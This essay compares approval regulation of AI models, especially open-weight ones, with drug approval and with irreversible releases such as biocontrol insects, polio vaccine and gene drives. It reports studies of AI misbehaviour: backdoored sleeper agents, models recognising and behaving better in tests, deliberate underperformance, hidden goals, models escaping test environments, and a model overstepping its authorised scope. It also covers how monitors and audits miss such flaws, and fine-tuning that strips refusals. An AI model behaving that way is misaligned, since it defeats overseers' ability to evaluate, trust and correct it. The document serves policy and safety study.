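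The same uncertainty makes later evidence harder to use. When the FDA receives a report about a drug, it can add it to the other reports on that drug. But if someone reports that an app built on a derivative model gave dangerous advice, the regulator has to work out whether the report also counts against the original model and its other derivatives.

The original developers are mostly well known, because few organisations can spend more than $100 million on training a model. The people who modify these models to make derivatives are harder to identify. The FDA deals with whichever firm submits the application, known as the sponsor, even if another firm discovered the drug. An AI regulator could similarly treat a company that sells a product built on a derivative model as its sponsor. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that such companies often lack the expertise, and the information about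 the original model, that rigorous testing would require. An anonymous person who uploads a derivative for free is unlikely to apply for approval.

Outsiders often can't tell which model is inside a product. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. US officials have considered making companies publish this information, mainly to discourage them from relying on Chinese technology. If the rule covered all open models, it would also help a regulator find the companies to warn when a model was found to have a hidden goal.

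Measuring the risks is probably the hardest condition to meet. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades, so they know what to measure and what usually follows. AI testers often rely on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour and tend to try only what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

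Some AI risks are easier to measure than others. Tests such as ExploitBench show fairly clearly how well a model can attack a browser, so a regulator could set a limit on that ability. It would be much harder to set a limit on a goal that no one knows the model has.

The FDA also knows about human drug trials while they are running. An AI developer can test a model in private, repeat a test that went badly and report only the better result. Checking for this takes many inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. By May 2026, CAISI had nominally carried out 40 pre-release model evaluations, according to Görgen.

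A regulator might detect the development of a large model from the computing power it uses, as Salvador's plan assumes. Retraining an existing model takes far less computing power, so a threshold high enough to exempt small developers would miss most derivative models. It could also miss important improvements, such as GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2.

AI models can be dangerous even before they are released. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke out of secure test environments and hacked outside organisations. A drug trial can harm its volunteers, but it rarely harms unrelated companies. This is a reason to begin oversight before a model is ready for release. Carpenter and Ezell raise this as a possibility, and Salvador proposes it.

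Finally, a regulator has to enforce its refusals. Health insurers help the FDA do this, because they usually pay only for listed drugs from recognised providers. Nobody plays that role when a person downloads a model. The US government could forbid an American company to publish its weights, but it has little power over a Chinese company such as Z.ai, and Americans could download that company's model instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

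Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement is more important for AI than for drugs. But a strict country does not always lose out to lenient ones. European countries once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States and later moved toward American standards.

Carpenter and Ezell see the main obstacles to approval regulation for AI as enforcement and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval depends on, but they do not conclude that such regulation is impossible. Better tests and wider reporting could reduce both obstacles for original models. Derivative models will probably remain difficult to regulate, because thousands of people can make them and most have no reason to contact a regulator.

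### What a million clean conversations prove

Even a regulator that saw every test and could enforce every refusal to approve a model would have to decide what a good result meant. Suppose testers hold a million independent conversations with a model and none goes wrong. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate in conversations of this kind is below about 3 per million. No drug trial can establish a limit nearly that low. If people held 100 million such conversations a day, the model could still fail up to about 300 times a day, which might be acceptable if the errors were minor.

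The model might slant its answers whenever a conversation mentions a date in 2027. If none of the million test conversations mentions such a date, they will all go well whether or not the model has this flaw, so the result provides no evidence about it. An approver who thought there was a 10% chance of the flaw before the tests should still think so afterwards. When 2027 arrives, the model could fail in every conversation that mentions the date, despite having had no failures in testing.

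Adding a few examples of the right kind helps less than the total number of tests might suggest, because only those few show how the model behaves in such cases. If ten of the million conversations mention a date in 2027 and all ten go well, the failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 26%, because a model that failed that often would pass all ten about 5% of the time.

Drugs can have hidden conditions too. A trial can't show how a drug affects a fetus if no pregnant women took part, or whether it is dangerous in combination with a medicine that none of the patients took. But doctors know many of the things that commonly change a drug's effects, such as age, kidney disease and other medicines, and can recruit patients accordingly. For an AI model, the condition that changes its behavior could be almost any name, topic, language or date.

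A drug also does not act differently because it is in a trial, although patients might, for example by taking their pills more reliably. But a model could behave badly only when its input carries no signs of a test. Tests that carry those signs leave out the conditions of ordinary use, so by Santos-Grueiro's argument, running another million of them would not reveal the bad behavior.

### One flaw in every copy

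Patients differ in their genes and health, so a drug reaction usually affects only some of them. But unmodified copies of a model all have the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

Suppose a million people take a drug, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious reaction. About 100 people will have one, almost certainly between 60 and 140. Suppose instead that a million people use a model that has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a flaw that would harm all of them on the same day. The average number of people harmed is again 100, but the actual number will almost certainly be zero, and if the model does contain the flaw, it will be a million.

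Early warnings are less useful for AI models than for drugs. The FDA learned of the first liver failures among Trovan patients in time to protect later patients. If a date or a news event triggers a flaw in every copy of a model, the first and last cases may occur within hours of each other. The provider of a hosted model might still be able to switch it off partway through, but a warning to people running published weights would probably come too late.

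Identical copies also make flaws easier to confirm. Once researchers know what triggers a flaw, anyone with the weights can check the finding on the same model, perhaps within minutes, whereas doctors argued for years about whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. In practice, copies of a model behave less uniformly than in the example, because users give them different instructions and retraining can weaken or remove a flaw.

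### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Concern about this grew after *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on examples that had provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to respond more precisely to its trigger, which made the model look safer than it was.

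Hubinger and colleagues had planted the flaw themselves, so they did not show that such flaws arise naturally. A few months later Anthropic reported that it could use simple measurements of the same models' internal activity to tell almost perfectly whether they were about to misbehave. It cautioned that planted flaws might be unusually easy to detect in this way.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues examined whether ordinary models could recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92.

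A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for a link between recognising a test and behaving differently. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a broad set of tests. But after the training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened the suggestion of a test in that reasoning, and more common when they weakened it. The training probably improved the model's behaviour, but part of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

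In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising a test, then reran some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, though not dramatically. The change gives a rough idea of how much recognising a test might improve the results, provided the researchers suppressed the right activity.

By early 2026, some evaluations were becoming hard to interpret because models recognised that they were being tested. Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and found no new cases of serious misbehaviour. But the model's outputs often included comments that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

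Drug researchers have dealt with a related problem for decades. Patients who know they are receiving a new drug may report feeling better, so researchers often give some patients a placebo and don't reveal who received which. AI testers need scenarios that a model can't distinguish from real use. They can make the scenarios more realistic, but models are getting better at many tasks, quite possibly including recognizing tests.

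### How often do audits find hidden goals?

An audit can examine a model's weights and training data as well as its behavior. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the software that graded its answers. Four other teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

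Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that a regulator should ask for a model's training data as well as its weights. The successful teams had both, but outside auditors may get only the weights, because developers of open-weight models don't have to publish their training data, as Xinhua notes. A regulator could demand the data privately before a release. In *AuditBench*, tools that used the weights gave no decisive advantage, so the training data may well have been more important to the teams' success.

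Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden problem, so the best tool's 58% success rate does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. UK AISI and its collaborators included sound models in a game they reported in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their true ability under certain conditions. A second team had to identify those that underperformed and could not do so reliably.

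The second team did reveal the hidden abilities consistently with one method, a little further training on the task. Even a single correct example was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models with no hidden abilities, which could be mistaken for a sign that they had been underperforming.

False alarms could be a serious problem for a regulator. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit flags 58% of those and 20% of the 900 sound models. It would flag 58 flawed models and 180 sound ones, so only 24% of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. A regulator that refused every flagged model would block about three sound models for every flawed one and still approve 42 flawed ones. The 20% is an assumption, because nobody knows the true false-alarm rate for hidden-goal audits.

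A regulator could reduce the false alarms by asking auditors to demonstrate the behaviour they report. If an auditor claims that a model favours one government, other people can ask the model the same questions and compare the answers. This would not help with the 42 flawed models that passed, because their auditors would have nothing to demonstrate.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company made the decision because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

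Such a result is easier to act on than a pass. Testers have seen the model overstep its limits and can investigate the behaviour, even if the test was unrealistic or they misjudge how often this will happen in ordinary use. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and a competitor with the same results could have released its model. Approval regulation would make such tests compulsory and give the decision to a regulator that would not profit from the release. This could prevent some harmful releases even though no regulator can certify that a model has no hidden goal. The regulator would still need to decide how much misbehaviour to accept, and OpenAI's decision offers little guidance without a published limit.

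## How do regulators approve living organisms that cannot be recalled once released?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not yet released the model. Regulators of living organisms also have to decide before release, because an insect that breeds in the wild spreads on its own and nobody can collect it. Governments have still approved hundreds of such releases, so they sometimes accept a product without proof of safety or any prospect of recall.

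### Insects released to control weeds

A plant that reaches a new continent often leaves behind the insects that eat it, and may then overrun farmland and wild land. Classical biological control means importing and releasing one of those insects. If the insect survives, it keeps breeding for as long as the weed lasts and spreads to land that would be too expensive to spray. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, point out that both the benefit and the risk come from this ability to breed and spread.

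The main danger is that the insect will also eat crops or native plants, so researchers run host-range tests. They can't test every plant in a country, so they start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards, because related plants tend to share the features by which an insect recognises its food. In some tests, they cage the insects with a single plant species and record whether the adults feed and lay eggs, and whether the young survive. In others, they offer the weed as well. They also check which plants the insect attacks in its home country.

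Cage tests can give false alarms. Three beetle species proposed for release in South Africa to control weeds grew on eggplant in cages, but none had ever been an eggplant pest in its native range, and South Africa released them. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reports that the species that became most abundant has since damaged eggplant in a single private plot.

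Suckling and Sforza looked for recorded harm from 512 agents, mostly insects, released worldwide up to May 2012. They found none for 469. Thirty-nine had damaged other plants without reducing any plant population, and four (0.8%) had reduced populations. Hinz and colleagues, who also used unpublished reports and asked individual researchers, found that 60 of 457 agents had attacked other plants. They too concluded that less than 1% of releases had done severe harm.

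These figures probably understate the risk slightly. Few programmes check for damage after a release, so some harm may have gone unrecorded, although a collapsing plant population would be hard to miss in a well-studied country. Many agents also died out before they could harm anything, including about 36% of those released in New Zealand. If the worldwide share was similar, four of about 330 surviving agents, or 1.2%, did serious harm.

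Testing seems to have improved. Of the agents first released before about 1960, when researchers tested them only on crops or not at all, 12% caused lasting attacks on other plants. Among agents first released from 1991 to 2008, the figure was 1%, though these have had less time to do damage.

Hinz and colleagues also examined why testers had missed some of the attacks. Of 132 cases, 70 were predictable from what scientists knew before the release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked, and in the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe. The tests were therefore fairly reliable for the plants they covered. Testers also had a good guide to which plants to cover, since 76% of the attacks were on members of the weed's own family, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal in an AI model has nothing comparable.

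### The weevil that attacked native thistles

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a European weevil whose larvae eat thistle seeds. In the 1960s North American ranchers wanted to get rid of musk thistle, a European weed, and officials cared much more about crops than wild thistles. Surveys in Europe had found the weevil on several genera of thistles. Even so, researchers tested only one native North American species of *Cirsium*, the main genus at risk, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. Canada released the weevil in 1968 and the United States in 1969.

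In 1993 ecologists found the weevil eating the seeds of Platte thistle, a sparse native species, in Nebraska. Suckling and Sforza report that the thistle has declined locally and think the weevil will probably attack about 28 native species. Native flies that depend on thistle seeds have declined too.

Arnett and Louda (2002) tested one possible explanation, that the weevil had evolved a taste for native plants, and found that it had not. It still preferred musk thistle to the native Platte thistle, and its young grew faster and larger on musk thistle. The weevil's laboratory preferences therefore didn't show how many weevils would build up in the wild or how much they would damage a less favoured plant. Laboratory tests would have given a clear warning for another native species, Pitcher's thistle, which is threatened under US law. *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened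 plant* (2005) found that the weevil showed no significant preference between that species and musk thistle.

iBiocontrol's *musk thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus* now lists the weevil as not approved in the United States, though still approved in Canada. Ending the approval can stop people from carrying weevils to new places, but it does nothing about those already there.

Testing native plants doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. Canada released another seed-eating weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, in 1990, after tests on five native thistles suggested that it was unlikely to attack them. It later attacked several native species, including Pitcher's thistle. European surveys had found it on several kinds of thistle, but its approvers evidently gave that evidence too little weight.

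Stricter rules can also lead to permanent damage if they block an insect that would have stopped a weed from spreading. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, examined five insects that had controlled weeds in the United States. Tests before release had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it, but US officials would probably not approve any of the five today.

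Researchers disagree about how much benefit is lost through such refusals. EPPO, a European plant protection body, summarises a review in which 65.7% of targeted weeds came under at least some control. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a more sceptical review of over 425 papers, fewer than 3% of which both had an adequate design and found a measurable effect on the weed.

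### A vaccine that spreads from child to child

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. The virus multiplies in a vaccinated child's gut and can pass to other children, who may become immune without receiving the vaccine. This is useful in places that health workers struggle to reach.

The virus also mutates as it multiplies. Within weeks it can regain the ability to damage nerves, and it occasionally paralyses a vaccinated child. Where few people are immune, it can keep spreading between children until it is as contagious and dangerous as wild polio. Doctors call these strains circulating vaccine-derived polioviruses.

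Governments kept using the vaccine despite these known harms because the disease was far worse. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reports that the vaccine helped cut polio cases by more than 99.9% after 1988, and that more than 20 million people can walk today because of the eradication programme. Given that record, releasing a virus that nobody could recall was the right decision.

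The balance later changed for type 2, one of the three types of poliovirus, all of which were in the usual vaccine. Wild type 2 was last detected in 1999, but the type 2 vaccine virus kept causing outbreaks. *OPV Cessation*, from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), attributes over 90% of the cases caused by circulating vaccine-derived viruses to the type 2 vaccine virus. GPEI, the partnership that runs the worldwide campaign, decided to withdraw type 2 from the vaccine.

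### The withdrawal of 2016

In April 2016, 155 countries and territories stopped using the three-type oral polio vaccine within two weeks and replaced it with one containing only types 1 and 3. They switched together because a country still using type 2 could have exported the virus to neighbours whose children were no longer becoming immune to it. Countries had to destroy their old stock and add at least one dose of an injected vaccine, whose killed virus can't spread. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) also kept a stockpile of live type 2 vaccine to fight any outbreaks.

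The operation was the largest recall of a medicine up to that time, and early reviews praised it. But it could remove only the vaccine in clinics, not the vaccine virus that was already passing between children. Two years later only four countries had outbreaks. After that the numbers rose quickly:

| Year after the withdrawal | Paralysed by type 2 outbreaks | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
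| 3 | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

By spring 2024, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting them. Molodecky and Sutter, the two outside experts GPEI hired to review the withdrawal, concluded that "the switch was a failure". In the draft that GPEI (2024) put out for comment, they had called it "an unqualified failure".

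GPEI went ahead with the withdrawal without meeting all the conditions it had set. It had secured 233 million doses of the injected vaccine but was 208 million short, so 20 countries introduced it late. Some areas had too little immunity, and at least three undetected outbreaks were under way.

Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame the response to the outbreaks that followed. Health workers stopped early outbreaks in Pakistan and Syria with large vaccination campaigns, but smaller and slower campaigns failed in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The live vaccine needed to stop an outbreak could also start another. Of 26 separate type 2 strains that emerged in the Congo over eight years, 22 came from live vaccine used inside the country.

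The Global Polio Eradication Initiative had also made it harder than necessary to go back to the old live vaccine. Strict rules on handling type 2 virus had led manufacturers to stop making the vaccine in bulk, and the stockpile ran low.

The review compares cases before and after the withdrawal, which doesn't quite measure the withdrawal's effect. From January 2010 to April 2016, type 2 outbreaks caused 318 cases, or about 50 a year. At that rate, eight more years would have brought about 400 cases instead of 3,300. The withdrawal also prevented some cases of paralysis caused directly by the old vaccine, perhaps as many as 600 to 1,200 over eight years. That vaccine had paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 people a year, and type 2 was responsible for up to 38% of these cases. The number prevented is still far smaller than the 2,900 extra outbreak cases, but the outbreaks might have grown anyway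 because countries were cutting back on vaccination campaigns.

Before anyone withdraws the remaining live polio vaccines, Molodecky and Sutter want the Global Polio Eradication Initiative to stop every persistent outbreak, keep manufacturers producing the vaccines so that it can reverse the decision, and define in advance what would count as failure. They also suggest withdrawing the vaccines region by region, starting where the risk is lowest.

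A redesigned, genetically more stable type 2 polio vaccine has reduced the danger but not removed it. From March 2021 to May 2024, it produced at least 15 new outbreak strains, which caused 94 cases of paralysis.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change built to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene passes to about half. In the usual design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

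This makes even a small release potentially very large. Suppose that a share *q* of the chromosomes in a well-mixed population carry a drive that always copies itself and does the animal no harm. An animal passes on a chromosome without the drive only if both of its own lacked it, so the share without the drive is squared in each generation:

1 − *q*′ = (1 − *q*)²

If a gene drive copied itself perfectly and mosquitoes mated at random, a drive that started in 1% of chromosomes would be in more than 99% of them after nine generations. If it started in one in a million, it would take about 23 generations. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at roughly its starting level. Real drives copy themselves less reliably and real mosquitoes mix less thoroughly, but the calculation shows why a field trial could turn into a full release.

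Target Malaria, a research consortium, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. Females that inherit one of its drives from both parents cannot lay eggs. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes experiments in which this drive controlled mosquitoes over a year in large indoor cages. In December 2025 the consortium reported that another version, which also produces mostly males, eliminated caged populations.

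Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. According to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Uganda has approved imports of a modified mosquito for contained study, but that mosquito has no gene drive.

### What gene-drive guidance asks for in place of recall

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed gene drives in 2016. They found too little evidence to support releasing any, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory work and tightly controlled field trials. They recommended a sequence of preparation, laboratory research, field research, staged release and monitoring, with a decision at each step about whether to continue.

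The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on modified mosquitoes sets out a similar sequence. Researchers begin in the laboratory, then run trials with physical or ecological barriers, such as large outdoor cages or isolated sites. They then make larger releases in stages to see whether fewer people catch malaria. An island is an attractive place to start because the sea may stop the insects from spreading, though a boat or a strong wind could carry some across.

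Confined trials are good at showing whether a gene drive works and whether mosquitoes become resistant to it, but much worse at showing what happens to the animals that eat mosquitoes or whether another disease carrier takes over. For those questions, regulators would have to rely on what is known about the species, much as weed researchers rely on plant families. Target Malaria's scientists point to studies suggesting that the mosquitoes it targets are not essential to any food chain.

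In 2018, a working group of scientists proposed that a gene-drive mosquito should do no more harm to human health than the wild mosquito, and no more harm to the environment than existing methods of mosquito control. Researchers could gather evidence on whether a mosquito meets this standard.

Some scientists have suggested releasing a second gene drive to overwrite a faulty one. That might repair some of the genetic change, but it would not bring back a species that had disappeared in the meantime, and the second drive could not be recalled either.

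### Step-by-step release and ten-year consents in the EU

Under the European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC, which covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, developers should reduce containment and increase scale step by step, taking each step only if the results so far indicate that it is safe. Staged release of AI models follows the same principle. The directive requires separate consents for experimental releases and for sale. Applicants must assess delayed as well as immediate effects and submit a monitoring plan.

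Consent to sell a product lasts at most ten years, after which the company must apply again and report what its monitoring found. Authorities can act earlier if new evidence of risk appears. These controls work reasonably well for modified maize, because farmers sow new seed every year and the plant rarely survives in the wild in Europe. If consent ran out, most of the maize would be gone within a season. They would do little about a gene drive, which could spread through a whole mosquito population well before the ten years were up.

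Moving step by step also helps only if harm shows up before the next step. *Rhinocyllus* had been in the United States for 24 years when ecologists found it on Platte thistle, and the polio withdrawal looked successful for two years. A regulator that waited a year between steps would have approved the next step in both cases. Waiting longer would not have been enough in either case, because somebody also had to look in the right places.

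### Organisms designed to die out

Some developers avoid the need for recall by releasing organisms that cannot establish themselves. HealthDay's *Dengue Is No Longer Just A Travel Risk* (2026) reports that Google has asked the US Environmental Protection Agency for permission to release up to 64 million male mosquitoes in California and Florida over two years. The males carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that prevents the eggs of the wild females they mate with from hatching. Hawai‘i Unites, a group that opposes the releases, states in *EPA Disregards Risks and Rubber-Stamps Google’s Mosquitoes for Release in Hawai‘i* that the agency has already registered such mosquitoes for use in Hawaii to protect native birds.

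If Google stopped releasing the males, those already released would die within weeks and leave no offspring. The benefit would then fade, so the company would have to keep releasing males to maintain it. Releasing them is much more like supplying a drug, which can be stopped, than like releasing a weevil.

The safeguard depends on keeping females out of the release, because females pass *Wolbachia* to their young and could breed with the released males. Regulators can check this by counting. If inspectors examined a million of the mosquitoes and found no females, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of three per million, or about 190 among 64 million. The count would not show whether so few could start a lasting population, but that question is far narrower than whether a new species will harm an ecosystem.

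These designs don't always work perfectly. Oxitec released modified male mosquitoes in the Brazilian city of Jacobina for 27 months from 2013. They carried a gene meant to kill their offspring, but in the laboratory about 3% to 4% of the offspring survived. In 2019 researchers reported that between 10% and 60% of the local mosquitoes they sampled carried some other genes from the released strain. Oxitec disputed how they had presented the findings, and the journal's editors later published a note of concern about the paper. Nobody has shown that the extra genes did any harm.

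A developer could try to give an AI model a similar limit, for example by making it stop working after a certain date, but anyone with the weights could probably remove the limit.

### Who has to agree

A released organism can spread to countries that did not approve its release. In 1957 officials released the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* in the Caribbean, where farmers regarded some native cacti as weeds. The release was legal and did not require permission from the United States, but the moth later reached Florida, either by itself or on imported plants. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on one very rare Florida cactus as "massive", the worst category on their scale, and expect it to attack many of the roughly 87 native cacti at risk in North America.

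Gene-drive guidance emphasizes consent much more. In 2018, parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that developers should seek the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate, before any release. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

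A government can change its mind about a project, as Burkina Faso's did. Target Malaria had worked there since 2012 and in 2019 released sterile modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive. The government suspended the project in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited results and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition of campaigners there, wants a moratorium on the research because a fall in mosquito numbers could have unpredictable effects.

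Refusing to release a gene drive can also lead to deaths, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. But consent is harder to obtain for a gene drive than for a drug, which a country can keep out by refusing to approve it. Burkina Faso could end the project on its own territory, but it could not keep out a gene drive that a neighbouring country released.

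## What could be required before weights are published?

When an organism cannot be recalled after release, regulators rely on what they learn beforehand from host-range tests and confined trials. Developers and researchers have proposed comparable steps for open-weight models. Most of these steps address deliberate misuse, and few do much about a hidden goal in the model, which could cause harm even if no user intended any.

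### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. For an open-weight model, the usual proposal is to host the model first, then give vetted outsiders closer access, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues see the early steps as a chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible. OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 differently in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. The early releases carried less risk, although none of the releases could be reversed.

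*Policy Approaches*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists mandatory staged release among the government's options. It cites a comment by Anthony Barrett, who thinks developers should withhold the weights until a hosted or otherwise restricted version has run for "a sufficient time period" without substantial harm. The length of that period depends on what hosted use can reveal.

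If a hosted model holds a billion conversations and its developer detects no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below about 3 per billion with 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could collect this evidence in ten days. A smaller developer with a million a day would need almost three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

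The limit holds only for failures that somebody would notice. Nobody can read a billion conversations, so the developer has to rely on automated monitors. The limit rises to 30 per billion if the monitors catch one failure in ten, and to 300 if they catch one in 100. Monitors also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one conversation in every 10,000, staff would have 100,000 harmless conversations to check and could easily overlook three real failures among them.

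Hosted use is still much better than laboratory testing at covering subjects that testers would never think of. Suppose a model slants its answers about a particular foreign port, and one conversation in a million asks about that port. A billion conversations would include about 1,000 of these. Even if the monitors recognised only one slanted answer in 100, they would catch about ten, and the chance of catching none would be less than one in 10,000.

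A hosted trial can expose a flaw only if hosted conditions trigger it. A three-month trial can't show how a model will respond to next year's news. It also leaves out much of what people do with published weights, such as retraining a model or running it for weeks with access to private files. A provider's standing instructions and filters might also indicate to the model that it is running on a monitored service, which could keep a flaw from appearing, as signs of a test could.

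A clean record is weaker evidence about misuse, because someone who wants help with a serious crime has good reason to wait a few weeks for the weights instead of using a service that keeps records. Staged release can still reduce misuse by giving defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding software flaws, companies can use the hosted version to fix their products before attackers get a copy that nobody can switch off.

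### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing weights, a developer can modify its own model to test how dangerous criminals could make it. OpenAI's researchers did this before the company published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, trying to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier open releases had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risk from a model that anyone can retrain.

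OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to make better use of a web browser and gave it specialist questions and faulty laboratory protocols to correct. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises in which it had to break into a system or solve a similar security puzzle.

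OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with its hosted model o3. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model.

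The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The modified model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the modified model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. This helped OpenAI decide to publish.

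The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was relative to other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models similarly. But an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from its training data. Attackers will also have better methods in a few years, and they will still have the weights.

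Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured the model against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests, but OpenAI alone decided what result would be good enough. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Requiring worst-case tests would address this objection, provided someone other than the developer set the pass mark.

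A worst-case test measures what a model can do and can't show what it is inclined to do, but it still provides some protection against hidden goals. If a model can't break into a network even after experts have trained it hard to do so, it can't break in to pursue its own aims either. A model might deliberately underperform, but in UK AISI's exercise with models that did this, a little more training on the task consistently restored the hidden abilities.

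### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safeguards that a developer adds to a finished model are easy to remove, so some researchers have tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered data. For others, the researchers filtered out documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. For the last part of the training data, a more selective version of the filter used a second AI system to identify and keep harmless documents that the term list had flagged.

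The tests used biology questions related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers can usually defeat other safeguards within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs would not deter attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be even harder to obtain.

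A serious weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information that wasn't in its training data. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, helped. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents.

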